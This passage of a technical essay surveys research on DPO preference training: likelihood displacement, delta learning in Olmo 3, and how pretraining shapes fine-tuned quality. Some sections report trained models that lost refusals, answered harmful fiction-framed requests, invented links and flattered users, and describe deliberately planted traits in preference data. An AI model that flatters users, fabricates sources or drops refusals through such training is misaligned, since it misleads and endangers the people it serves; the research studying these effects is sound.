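Sharing its teachers' errors therefore doesn't always harm the student. In the third arrangement, the weaker teacher has more of the shared error, so moving away from that teacher also removes the error from the student. The fourth arrangement is dangerous because the better teacher has the student's bad habit and the weaker teacher doesn't, so training on the preference reinforces the habit.

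Real language models learn from overlapping text, and their errors are surely not random. Two models of one family probably share many errors, which would make pairs labelled by model size more useful, but Curci and colleagues found that such pairs often failed to help. The theorem also predicts that gains keep growing with the gap between the teachers, whereas Geng and colleagues saw them level off in language models. I would trust the direction the theorem identifies more than any number it yields.

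### What a finite dataset leaves open

The formula requires enough data to estimate a ratio for every response. In practice, a long response usually appears only once, as either preferred or rejected, so its estimated ratio is infinite or zero. As in the earlier toy case with three responses, the loss doesn't determine which responses gain the probability taken from the rejected one. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the preferred response may end up with a probability of only 0.1.

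A student that surpasses its preferred responses has to move some probability from them to other responses. In the earlier table, the fair response has a ratio above 1, yet its probability falls from 0.50 to 0.39 at $\beta = 0.5$ because the excellent response gains more. A student can therefore improve while the preferred response's probability falls, depending on which responses gain probability.

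Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall likelihood displacement and show that the lost probability can move to very bad responses. They trained on one prompt at a time, each asking whether the model agrees with a statement, and used one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", also lost nearly all its probability for "Yes", but the gains went to harmless variants such as "yes".

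The cause resembles the subtraction of the two teachers. A language model's last layer holds a vector for every token, and a token scores highly when its vector points in the same direction as the network's internal state. A training step moves that state along the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's, so whatever the two vectors share cancels. In the logistic regression example, the shared part could be an error. For "No" and "Never", the shared part is presumably much of their negative meaning, and what remains can favour "Yes".

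*What Matters in Data for DPO?* gives a simpler account, with a theorem that training leaves the probability of any response outside the data unchanged. This example also contradicts that account, because "Yes" was in neither response of the pair. Shared weights allow a student to reach responses it never saw in training, whether better or worse.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues used the network's internal states to measure how similar the two responses in each pair were, then trained on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback. The preferred responses' probability fell more in groups where the paired responses were more similar, and rose in the least similar group. Comparing only the wording of the responses did not predict the effect.

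The danger was clearest when they trained models to refuse unsafe requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%, although refusals were always preferred to answers that complied. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so training often lowered the probability of one refusal to favour another. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less than filtering the pairs did.

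Won and colleagues explain falling probabilities more favourably. They argue that general instruction following involves many qualities, so the update spreads probability over many responses instead of concentrating it on a few. Their experiments link this kind of update to better instruction following, and more concentrated updates to better answers on knowledge questions. Their explanation may fit ordinary chat data well, and Razin and colleagues agree that displacement there is often benign. But the variety of qualities can't be the only cause of displacement, since a single prompt with one-token answers was enough to produce it.

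### Tuned models still rank many pairs wrongly

If students reached the ideal DPO solution, they would usually give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. But Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found that a range of preference-tuned models did this for fewer than 60% of pairs on common datasets. On the AlpacaFarm validation set, Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 42% of pairs correctly, or 54% after an adjustment for length. With perfect optimisation, it would have reached about 98% or 99% at a typical value of $\beta$.

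They also followed Pythia-2.8B through DPO training on Anthropic's dialogue data. When its validation loss was lowest, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the rankings the reference model got wrong. Most of the fall in the loss came from wider margins on pairs it already ranked correctly.

The loss allows this. Suppose the reference model's log-probability is higher for the rejected response by $c$. Chen and colleagues show that the student ranks the pair correctly only once its loss on that pair is at most $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. Training starts from a loss of 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 5 requires the loss to fall to 0.47, which is achievable, but a gap of 50 requires it to fall to 0.007. Long responses can easily produce gaps of that size, because every token contributes to the log-probability.

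A student can rank responses poorly and still produce better samples, because its probabilities only need to shift in the right direction. At $\beta = 1$, the ideal student in the first table still gives the fair response a higher probability than the excellent one, 0.49 against 0.38, even though its average score has risen from 0.45 to 0.62. But the poor rankings do show that real students don't improve by reaching the ideal solution, so the ratio formula is better evidence about the direction in which DPO pushes a student than about where the student ends up.

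Going further towards the ideal may even be harmful. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training. Once the weights had moved far from the reference model, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy and the loss on test data kept improving. This fits the sweet spot in the logistic regression theorem, though the experiment used one dataset and measured win rates on prompts from the training set.

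### Adding a small model's tuning to a larger one

The two sides of the ratio don't have to be a larger and a smaller model. They can be one small model before and after preference training. With $p_{\text{before}}$ and $p_{\text{after}}$ for the small model and $\pi_{\text{large}}$ for an untuned larger one, and $\beta = 1$, the formula becomes

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{large}}(y)\, \frac{p_{\text{after}}(y)}{p_{\text{before}}(y)}$$

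Suppose that tuning raises the small model's probability of a correct answer from 10% to 30%. If the large model alone is right half the time, the combination is right 79% of the time.

Geng and colleagues cite a 2024 method of this kind by Zhu, He and colleagues, which uses a modified DPO loss to train a model with 7 billion weights on the change that alignment made to a model with 1.5 billion. Another approach, proxy-tuning, avoids training the large model by adding the small model's change in log-probability to the large model's own log-probability at every token. However, it requires running three models to write each response, and it applies the ratio one token at a time rather than to whole responses.

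This ratio has an advantage over pairs labelled by size because the tuned and untuned small models share their pretraining, so many of their errors should cancel, as in the more favourable rows of the table of teachers. But the ratio also carries over whatever else the tuning changed, including stylistic habits that the large model may not need. It is least reliable for responses that only the large model would write, because both small models give them tiny probabilities, and the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be large by chance.

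## What the difference between two responses teaches

According to the ratio formula, DPO shifts a student toward whatever distinguishes the preferred generator from the rejected one. But a large model's responses differ from a small one's in many ways. They are more often correct and more coherently reasoned, and they may be longer or less often refusals. The formula doesn't show which of these differences produces the gain, or whether the preferred response also has to be good in itself.

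### Weak pairs for a reasoning model

Geng and colleagues mostly trained students that answer directly. *Decomposing the Delta* instead uses Nemotron-8B, a student that writes out long reasoning before its answer, and compares two sets of preference pairs on mathematics problems:

- **Strong pairs:** DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, wrote both responses. An automatic check established that the preferred answer was correct and the rejected one wrong.
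- **Weak pairs:** The small model s1-7B wrote the preferred response and the even smaller s1-3B wrote the rejected one. Nothing checked the answers.

DPO improved the student by a similar amount whether the preferred responses came from DeepSeek-R1 or s1-7B. SFT on the preferred responses improved the student when they came from DeepSeek-R1 but made it worse when they came from s1-7B.

The scores that *Decomposing the Delta* reports for the untrained models give these averages over its seven mathematics benchmarks:

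| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| s1-3B | 34.7 |
| s1-7B | 51.4 |
| Nemotron-4B | 70.5 |
| Nemotron-8B (the student) | 71.1 |
| s1-32B | 72.5 |
| Nemotron-49B | 74.0 |

The student started almost 20 points ahead of s1-7B, which scored higher only on GSM8K, a benchmark of school math word problems. This is therefore a clear example of claim (c), with a much weaker generator than in most of the earlier experiments.

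Another experiment kept s1-3B as the generator of rejected responses and used progressively stronger models to generate the preferred ones. The student's mathematics scores hardly changed, but its science and coding scores rose. *Decomposing the Delta* attributes these gains to the wider gap between preferred and rejected responses. However, the preferred responses also improved at every step, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the gap from the effect of their quality. Nemotron-49B scores 77.0 on MMLU-Pro, a test of expert knowledge, compared with the student's 57.7. Some of the improvement could be ordinary learning from a better model, although mathematics problems would teach the student few facts about other sciences.

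### Preferring the wrong answer

Correctness is the most obvious difference that a model might learn from. To test this, *Decomposing the Delta* had Nemotron-4B answer 3,500 mathematics problems, then built four datasets of paired responses from its answers. In the first dataset, the preferred response was correct and the rejected one was incorrect. The second reversed this. Both responses were correct in the third and incorrect in the fourth.

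All four datasets raised the student's average in mathematics, from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0, including the one with wrong answers preferred to right ones. The usual arrangement, with correct answers preferred to incorrect ones, raised it most, and pairs of two incorrect answers raised it least.

The ratio formula predicts a different result. If the preferred responses are always wrong and the rejected ones always right, the ideal student answers every question incorrectly. If both responses are correct and come from the same model, and the preferred one is chosen at random, the ratio is 1 everywhere and training should change nothing.

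It also seems to contradict Geng and colleagues, whose reversed pairs lowered the student's score. The results may differ because the two experiments reversed different things. Geng and colleagues preferred a weaker model's responses to a stronger model's, which reversed every difference between the two models. The pairs from Nemotron-4B reversed only the correctness of the final answer. A long solution can be sound apart from one arithmetic error, so the reasoning behind a wrong answer may be as good as the reasoning behind a right one. *Decomposing the Delta* favours this explanation and concludes that much of the signal lies in the reasoning. But wrong solutions presumably contain worse reasoning on average, so preferring them should still do slight harm.

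The gains may also be partly luck. At the start of training, swapping the two responses in a pair exactly reverses the DPO update, so if a small step in one direction helps, the same step in the other should do about as much harm. The steps in *Decomposing the Delta* were probably small, since its learning rate was only a tenth of that in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. *Decomposing the Delta* also kept the best-performing checkpoint from each run, while the untrained student had only one version to test. Picking the best checkpoint could make all four datasets look helpful, especially since the smallest gain is 0.8 points.

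In the experiment, checking the answers added little for a student model that was already good at mathematics. The gain from preferring wrong answers would have to appear again in repeated runs before it could count as evidence against the earlier result.

### Selecting pairs by their reasoning

If correctness explains little of the gain, the quality of the reasoning might explain more. *Decomposing the Delta* had a language model, GPT-OSS-120b, rate responses from 1 to 5 on five properties:

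- factuality, meaning correct use of the values and conditions in the problem
- strategy coherence, or whether the overall plan makes sense
- step coherence, or whether each step follows from the one before
- computational precision
- signal-to-noise, meaning how little of the text is repetition or digression

It then took 16,500 pairs in which s1-32B's response was preferred to s1-3B's, and trained students on the 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 pairs with the widest gap in one property. With only 1,000 pairs, the student gained up to 2 points on the easier mathematics benchmarks and 2.3 on the harder ones. With 5,000, it came within 0.65 points of the 60% that a student trained on the full set scored on the harder benchmarks. Selecting pairs by step coherence most consistently gave the best or nearly the best results.

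It's hard to say how much of this is due to step coherence itself. Of the 1,000 pairs with the widest gap in step coherence, 87% were also among the top 1,000 for strategy coherence, so the experiment barely distinguishes the two. The comparison was with the full set rather than with 5,000 random pairs, so perhaps any 5,000 pairs would have been enough. The preferred generator, s1-32B, was slightly better than the student on average, so the experiment does not test weak pairs.

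### Does the preferred response have to be good?

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues that the quality of the preferred response matters far more than the gap in quality between it and the rejected one. Its most direct test uses UltraFeedback prompts and scores every response with a reward model. The datasets vary both how good the preferred responses are and how far below them the rejected ones score. Two more datasets keep the preferred responses from an earlier dataset and replace the rejected ones.

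The reward scores are negative, but only the differences between them matter. The student is Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and the AlpacaEval 2 scores are adjusted for length:

| Preferred responses | Average reward | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | – | 12.7 | 74.3 | 76.8 |
| Better, large gap | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 | 76.9 | 81.2 |
| Worse, large gap | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 | 73.8 | 80.5 |
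| Better, small gap | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 | 74.2 | 80.8 |
| Worse, small gap | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 | 72.3 | 78.0 |
| Same as "better, large gap" | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 | 76.5 | 81.3 |
| Same as "better, small gap" | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 | 75.1 | 80.5 |

Improving the preferred responses raised AlpacaEval 2 scores far more than widening the reward gap between preferred and rejected responses. With the preferred responses unchanged, a wider gap added only 1.4 and 0.8 points. Each extra point of reward for the preferred responses raised the score by 2.3 to 4.0 points, while each extra point of gap raised it by 0.3 to 0.9. Widening the gap didn't improve GSM8K scores.

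These results conflict with delta learning less than they seem to. Geng and colleagues found that widening the gap stopped helping past a certain point. If even the narrowest gap in this table is past that point, widening it should make little difference. We can't check this directly because the two experiments measure gaps on different scales.

The results also don't show that preferred responses must be better than the student's own. The dataset with the worst preferred responses still raised AlpacaEval 2 from 12.7 to 21.3 and GSM8K by 1.2 points, although it lowered IFEval, which tests instruction following, by 2 points. The experiment includes no reward scores for the student's own answers, so it doesn't test claim (c).

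This leaves the earlier disagreement over how much it helps to improve preferred responses that are already better than the student's. The large benefits were mostly on AlpacaEval 2, where the judge may give higher scores to the same polished style as the reward model that ranked the responses. If so, a student could gain a lot on this benchmark by learning that style, but much less on GSM8K, where only the answer counts.

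The results with s1-7B show that DPO data doesn't strictly need to include excellent responses. That model solved only 18.5% of problems from the AIME 2024 competition, compared with the student's 61.0%, yet its responses still helped as the preferred side of a pair. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues that excellent responses are required, because DPO otherwise has no direct signal to make them more likely. That signal is still useful, because without it training relies on the student to generalise in the right direction.

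Adding some of the student's own responses to the data also helped. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* sampled eight responses from the student for 10% of the prompts and put the best one into the pair. It became the preferred response if the reward model scored it above the original preferred response, and the rejected one otherwise. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 when the original preferred responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor. Doing this for 20% of the prompts brought no further improvement.

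### Delta learning in Olmo 3

The largest documented use of delta learning is in Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two main kinds of model: Think, which writes out its reasoning, and Instruct, which answers directly. Geng was one of the core contributors, so Olmo 3 tests delta learning at a larger scale but not independently.

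For the Think models, Ai2 collected 200,000 prompts and always used Qwen3 32B's response as the preferred one and Qwen3 0.6B's as the rejected one, with both models in reasoning mode. Earlier Ai2 recipes had a judge rank responses from many models, but few open models produced this kind of reasoning. Ai2 filtered the preferred responses, for example to remove mentions of other models' identities, and left the rejected ones unfiltered.

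They tested the pairs on a development version of the 7-billion-weight model:

| Model | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (preferred) | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Student before | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| Student after more SFT on the preferred responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
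| Student after DPO | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Further SFT lowered the student's score on all ten benchmarks, while DPO on pairs with the same preferred responses raised the average by 2.6 points. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that these responses were weaker than the student's earlier SFT data and so no longer worth imitating. However, Qwen3 32B, which wrote the preferred responses, beats the student by almost 13 points on average. The drop in scores could instead come from taking on another model's style of reasoning, as in the 2026 experiments where SFT on stronger models' responses made students worse.

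This is strong evidence that DPO can use responses that SFT can't, but it doesn't test whether a student can learn from responses worse than its own. The earlier Tülu experiment with Llama 3B and 1B tests that more cleanly. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026), a talk on putting delta learning into practice, adds that SFT on Llama 3B's responses lowered the student's GSM8K score from 76.0 to 70.3, whereas DPO had raised it.

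The final Think models also changed unevenly with DPO:

| Benchmark | 7B before | 7B after | 32B before | 32B after | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 90.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 75.6 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 95.4 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 86.5 |
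| Safety tests | 65.8 | 67.7 | 64.8 | 65.3 | 69.0 |

The coding gains are much too large to be noise, since Ettinger and colleagues measured a standard deviation of only 0.3 points between runs on LiveCodeBench. The drops on IFEval, where the standard deviation was 0.9 points, are probably real too. On AlpacaEval 2, the larger student started below Qwen3 32B and finished above it, which fits claim (b). But the lead is only 3 points, and the standard deviation is about 1.2 points per model, so luck could explain it.

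For the Instruct models, Ettinger and colleagues combined pairs labelled by model size with pairs ranked by a judge, and report that the two kinds complemented each other. According to Geng and Lambert, the developers deliberately included weak models among those the judge compared, and used the worst response as the rejected one. This choice implies that a poor rejected response matters more than *What Matters in Data for DPO?* would suggest. The Instruct recipe also adjusts response lengths in its pairs to encourage concise answers.

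Geng and Lambert report that the developers of SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face, arrived at a similar arrangement. Both examples date from 2025, so they can't show how common such data has become among the open models of 2026. Geng and Lambert also warn that testing preference data on only one student model can mislead developers. The lower-scoring of two SFT models sometimes ended up far ahead after DPO.

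### Unintended lessons

A preference label marks one whole response as better than another. If the preferred responses also tend to be longer or more flattering, the student can learn those traits along with whatever made the responses better. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, express this by splitting the reward into separate concepts:

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_i s_i(x,y) + \text{constant}$$

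Here $s_i$ measures how strongly a response shows concept $i$, such as helpfulness or formality. Every concept that correlates with the preferred label adds a term to the sum, including those nobody meant to reward. The sum assumes the concepts are statistically independent, which real concepts rarely are.

Bhalla and colleagues work at Goodfire, which sells tools based on its research into the internal workings of neural networks. Their method predicts how training on preference pairs will change a model's behaviour. Before training, it passes each pair through a model, records which internal features respond, and looks for those that differ reliably between preferred and rejected responses. *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in actual changes across behaviours (R² = 0.9).

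Most of the analysis used Dolci, Ai2's open preference data, in a version with about 260,000 pairs. This is not the 200,000-pair set for the Think models. Goodfire trained Llama models on it and found several changes that the developers are unlikely to have wanted:

- The models became more willing to answer harmful requests, especially when the prompt presented them as fiction. In some pairs, the preferred response played along with such a prompt and the rejected one refused.
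- They gave more links when asked for resources on sensitive topics, and almost all of the links were invented.
- They praised users who sent nonsensical but profound-sounding ideas about physics. Flattery hadn't increased overall, so a general test missed this.
- They readily wrote a strange kind of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The data contained a cluster of such requests, with a detailed story preferred to a polite refusal.

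Ai2 (2026) confirms that preference training weakened refusals in Olmo while improving its general abilities, and that Goodfire traced part of the problem to individual Dolci pairs. Geng and colleagues had also seen resistance to jailbreaks fall after DPO on their own pairs and on the original Tülu 3 data. But the Think models' safety scores rose slightly, so the effect depends on the data, the student and the test. A rule that always prefers the larger model's response could easily contribute to the problem, because it ignores whether that response should have been a refusal.

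To check whether the method finds real causes, Bhalla and colleagues planted known traits in the data, including frequent mentions of goblins. For 5% of the prompts, they wrote new pairs in which only the preferred response showed the trait. They also added the trait to the SFT data, because DPO is unlikely to teach a behaviour that the student almost never shows. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, even in unrelated contexts.

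They then tried four ways to keep the student from learning a planted trait $u$:

- removing the parts of the training data that show the trait
- subtracting the trait from the reward, so that $r$ becomes $r - \lambda s_u$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength
- adding an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the trait, then leaving it out when the model is in use
- shifting the model's internal activations towards the trait during training, so that its weights don't have to change to produce it

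In the last two methods, the prompt or the shift already accounts for the trait, so the student has less to learn from the label. All four methods substantially reduced the planted traits, though removing tokens was less reliable for diffuse ones such as cheerfulness. Goodfire reports that on the real Dolci data, its interventions preserved refusals and kept a similar gain in performance, but only partly removed the invented links and the flattery about physics.

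Geng and Lambert describe similar problems from the development of Olmo 3. Models introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. They also scored better on hallucination tests but seemed to make up more in ordinary use, which Geng and Lambert attribute to a bias towards longer responses.

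## Pretraining data as the source of better responses

The ratio formula can make an excellent response common only if the reference model already writes one occasionally. The reference model learned most of what it can write in pretraining, from far more text than any fine-tuning dataset contains. Perhaps students exceed their preferred responses because they draw on the best authors in that text instead of on the generator. The argument runs as follows:

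1. The pretraining text contains answers better than the fine-tuning responses.
2. The model learned to produce such answers.
3. Fine-tuning mainly shows the model which task to do, and does little to fix how well it does it.
4. The model's responses can therefore draw on the better text.

This argument doesn't depend on rejected responses, so it should apply to SFT as well as to DPO. In the original dialogue experiment, though, the SFT and DPO models had the same pretraining, and only the DPO model beat the preferred responses. Pretraining may have been necessary for that result, but it can't explain the difference between the two models.

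### Is the better text there, and does the model learn it?

When the preferred responses come from a 2022 chatbot, the pretraining data plausibly contains better answers. For example, its trillions of tokens will include a better explanation of how vaccines work than that chatbot would write. This is less clear for a request nobody has answered before, such as advice on a particular cover letter. The model then has to apply what it learned from good writers to a prompt they never saw.

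People also rarely write down every step of their reasoning, so ordinary web text has few examples of the long reasoning that current models produce. Developers now add such text on purpose. Ettinger and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 base models in three stages:

- Pretraining proper used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from the usual sources for open models, plus a new collection of academic PDFs.
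- Midtraining used 100 billion tokens chosen to improve code, mathematics and question answering. It deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning.
- A final stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens taught the models to handle longer documents.

Ai2 judged candidate midtraining mixes partly by how well the resulting models responded to post-training. The midtraining data is less than 2% of the total, but some of it resembles fine-tuning data much more than web text. A student model that went through midtraining may therefore have already trained on better responses than the preferred ones in its fine-tuning data. If it later exceeds those preferred responses, it may partly be imitating the better ones from midtraining.

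Pretraining can also teach a model things that improve its performance only after fine-tuning. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned snapshots of OLMo-1B from across its pretraining, all in the same way. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the base model's score stayed flat throughout pretraining, but after fine-tuning, later snapshots scored higher than earlier ones. Fine-tuning brought no improvement on tasks that the base model already did well, such as the commonsense test HellaSwag.

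The MNLI runs used SFT on a fixed set of 6,000 examples, so their result applies directly to offline training. But the later snapshots were trained on more text, not necessarily better text, so the experiment supports the claim that models learn more than appears in their outputs but doesn't establish that they learned it from the best authors.

### Examples reveal the level as well as the task

The claim that fine-tuning does not determine response quality is the weakest part of the argument. Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI described in 2021, is an early counterexample. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, by Chen, Tworek and colleagues, reports that Codex wrote worse programs when the example code in its prompt contained subtle bugs than when that code was correct. Asking Codex to write correct code did not close the gap, and the gap was wider for larger models.

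Codex matched the quality of the code in its prompt, even though the task was the same with either kind of example and it could write the better programs. This is how a model behaves when it has learned only to continue text. A current assistant may well fix the bug instead, but only after extensive training to be helpful.

A small calculation shows how quickly examples can settle the level. Suppose that a base model is a mixture of authors, 10% expert and 90% ordinary, so the odds that an expert is writing are 1 to 9. Let each fine-tuning example be twice as likely to come from an ordinary author as from an expert. If the model treats the examples as evidence about who is writing, each one halves the odds of an expert. After five examples, the odds are

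$$\frac{1}{9} \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \frac{1}{288}$$

The probability of an expert author has fallen from 10% to about 0.35%. If experts average 90 points and ordinary authors 50, the base model averages 54 and the fine-tuned model 50.1. The expert text is still in the pretraining data, but fine-tuning on these examples has made the model less likely to write like it. Real fine-tuning sets contain thousands of examples, so the effect could be far stronger. If the examples looked like expert work instead, the probability of an expert author would rise, and the model would again end up at the level of its examples.

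In this picture, a model that imitates its training examples can surpass them if no author in the mixture matches the generator of those examples. Suppose experts give good answers 95% of the time, ordinary authors 40%, and the generator 80%. Each good example multiplies the odds that the author is an expert by 2.375, and each bad one divides them by 12. Starting from odds of 1 to 9, twenty typical examples, of which 16 are good, raise the odds to about 5.5 to 1, and 50 raise them to about 1,900 to 1. The model then writes like an expert and gives good answers almost 95% of the time, compared with 80% in its examples.

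This version of the pretraining argument works but is fragile. If the generator gives good answers only 70% of the time, the same calculation leads to the ordinary author, and the model's rate of good answers drops to 40%. The break-even point is about 74%. The model also exceeds its examples only if it has to settle on one author. With more training, a real network can learn to write like an expert for 73% of its answers and like an ordinary author for the rest, which gives good answers 80% of the time, the rate that minimizes the SFT loss. So short training on good examples might make a student better than its examples, but imitation with enough data and training should still end at their level.

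Preference pairs supply what imitation lacks, a signal of which direction is better. Keep the same preferred responses, each twice as likely to come from an ordinary author, and pair each with a rejected response that is four times as likely to. If we count the rejected response as evidence against its likely author, each pair multiplies the odds of an expert by

$$\frac{1/2}{1/4} = 2$$

Five pairs raise the odds from 1:9 to 32:9, a probability of 78%. DPO doesn't perform exactly this calculation, but if training could change only the expert's share, DPO's first step on such a pair would also increase it. Imitating the five preferred responses can therefore make the expert almost disappear, while preference training on pairs with those same responses can make it dominate. In this account, pretraining supplies the expert and the difference between the responses trains the model to write like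 one, so the account depends on both explanations.

### Changing the pretraining and keeping SFT fixed

If fine-tuning does not fix the quality of a model's responses, changing the pretraining data should change the final scores, and changing the fine-tuning data should matter little. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested both predictions in *Front-Loading Reasoning*. They pretrained four models with 8 billion weights from scratch, each on a trillion tokens. One used general text, mathematics and code. The other three drew a fifth of their tokens from questions with reasoned answers, using a small, high-quality collection, a large, diverse one, or both. They then gave all four models SFT on the small, high-quality collection.

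| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average before SFT | Average after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 26.6 |
| Small, high-quality | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, diverse | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

The scores after SFT are lower because the tests were harder, so scores can only be compared within a column. With the SFT data fixed, changing the pretraining data changed the final average by about 24 points. Doubling the amount of SFT for the model without reasoning data raised its average only to 34.0, still below the other three. The last two models were level before SFT but 4 points apart afterwards, another effect of pretraining that appeared only after fine-tuning.

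The choice of SFT data also had a large effect on scores. The three models with reasoning data in pretraining averaged 45.0 after SFT on the small, high-quality collection and 31.5 after SFT on the large, diverse one.

Akter and colleagues also fine-tuned the model pretrained on the large, diverse collection, using either diverse data again or a subset containing only answers longer than 4,096 tokens. Its mathematics average was 28.4 with the diverse data and 61.0 with the long answers. Pretraining had probably included much of this material, or very similar text, so the long answers can't have taught the model much new mathematics. They may instead have led it to write the long, careful solutions it had already learned. Its instruction-following score fell from 57.6 to 39.9, so this way of writing did not suit every task.

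This evidence supports a weaker version of the pretraining argument, in which fine-tuning selects part of what the model learned, and that selection largely determines how good the responses are. However, the best pretraining mix contained the SFT dataset itself, so some of its lead could come from extra practice on the same examples. The model without reasoning data also has two different averages, 26.6 and 29.9, for what looks like the same SFT, which is a reason to be cautious about the numbers. And the pretraining mixes differed in subject and format as well as quality, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of better text.

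### Which pretraining text reinforcement learning brings out

Two other experiments change the pretraining data and then use reinforcement learning. They show how this later training selects from what a model has already learned, but they don't show that offline training can do the same.

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion weights on mathematical text and on up to three sets of solved problems. The solutions in each set had a recognisable format, so the researchers could tell which set the model was imitating:

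- **TinyGSM:** short programs written by GPT-3.5.
- **OpenMathInstruct1:** programs written by the open model Mixtral-8x7B.
- **OpenMathInstruct2:** solutions in ordinary language, written by the much larger Llama 3.1 405B.

This resembles the mixture of authors in the earlier calculation. The researchers trained the models with PPO on GSM8K's school word problems, rewarding only correct final answers. Within one pass through the questions, a small model pretrained on all three sets was producing answers almost entirely in TinyGSM's format, and its accuracy rose most during this change.

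The winning format was usually the most accurate one, but not always. Before PPO, a model pretrained on TinyGSM and four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 used OpenMathInstruct1's format 62% of the time and TinyGSM's, which was more accurate, 28% of the time. After PPO, it used TinyGSM's. With eight passes, the starting shares were similar and TinyGSM's format was still more accurate, but the model settled on OpenMathInstruct1's format and its final accuracy was lower. Rewarding correct answers can therefore reinforce the less accurate of two formats. The larger models tended to favour ordinary language, even where that format had been the rarest and TinyGSM's the most accurate at the start.

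The choice of pretraining data also affected problems outside the PPO training. The table gives the accuracy of the billion-weight models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Solved problems in pretraining | Before PPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8% | 9.6% |
| TinyGSM and four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | 8.6% | 12.6% |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4% | 43.6% |

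The models were still more than 30 points apart after the same PPO training, because it added 4 to 10 points to the scores they had after pretraining. OpenMathInstruct2 was better written, but it was also more relevant to this test because many of its problems are modelled on those in MATH.

Zhao and colleagues also tried expert iteration, which is closer to offline training. The model writes 64 answers to each question, then trains on the correct ones with SFT. This produced only a mild shift towards one format and did consistently worse than PPO, which the researchers attribute to restarting from the base model in every round. Simple arithmetic also suggests a mild shift, since keeping only correct answers scales each author's share roughly in proportion to its accuracy. If two authors write equally often and are right 40% and 20% of the time, the better one's share grows from a half to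 two thirds. Training on pairs of good and bad answers, as DPO does, could increase that share further, but *Echo Chamber* doesn't test DPO.

### How little pretraining text is enough

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) asked how much relevant text pretraining has to contain. They generated arithmetic word problems with a program, so they knew everything their models had seen. The models had 100 million weights and were pretrained on 10 billion tokens.

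In one experiment, researchers pretrained models on problems in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, that took from 2 to 20 arithmetic operations. For a second setting, such as teachers in schools, they included only the easiest problems, which took two operations, and varied the amount. They then used reinforcement learning on both settings at every level of difficulty. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 128 attempts had both the right answer and correct reasoning.

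When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models failed to transfer what they knew to that setting. With 1%, they solved problems there with as many as 20 operations. This supports the claim that a model needs some grounding from pretraining, but not the idea that it draws on better text, because the pretraining data contained no good solution to a hard problem in the second setting. The models had to combine the vocabulary of one setting with the methods they had learned in the other, using the reward to tell when they had succeeded.

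The effect of reinforcement learning also depended on the difficulty of the problems. On problems of a difficulty that pretraining had already covered, it made the models more reliable but did not increase the share of problems they could solve in 128 attempts. On slightly harder problems, it raised that share by up to 42 percentage points. With the total amount of computation fixed, midtraining on problems at the edge of what pretraining had covered, followed by reinforcement learning, beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

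The need for some pretraining exposure should carry over to DPO, which can't do much with a response that has almost zero probability under the reference model. The step from easy to hard problems is less likely to carry over, because offline training doesn't reward a model for finding a correct solution by chance.

### A theory of pretraining coverage

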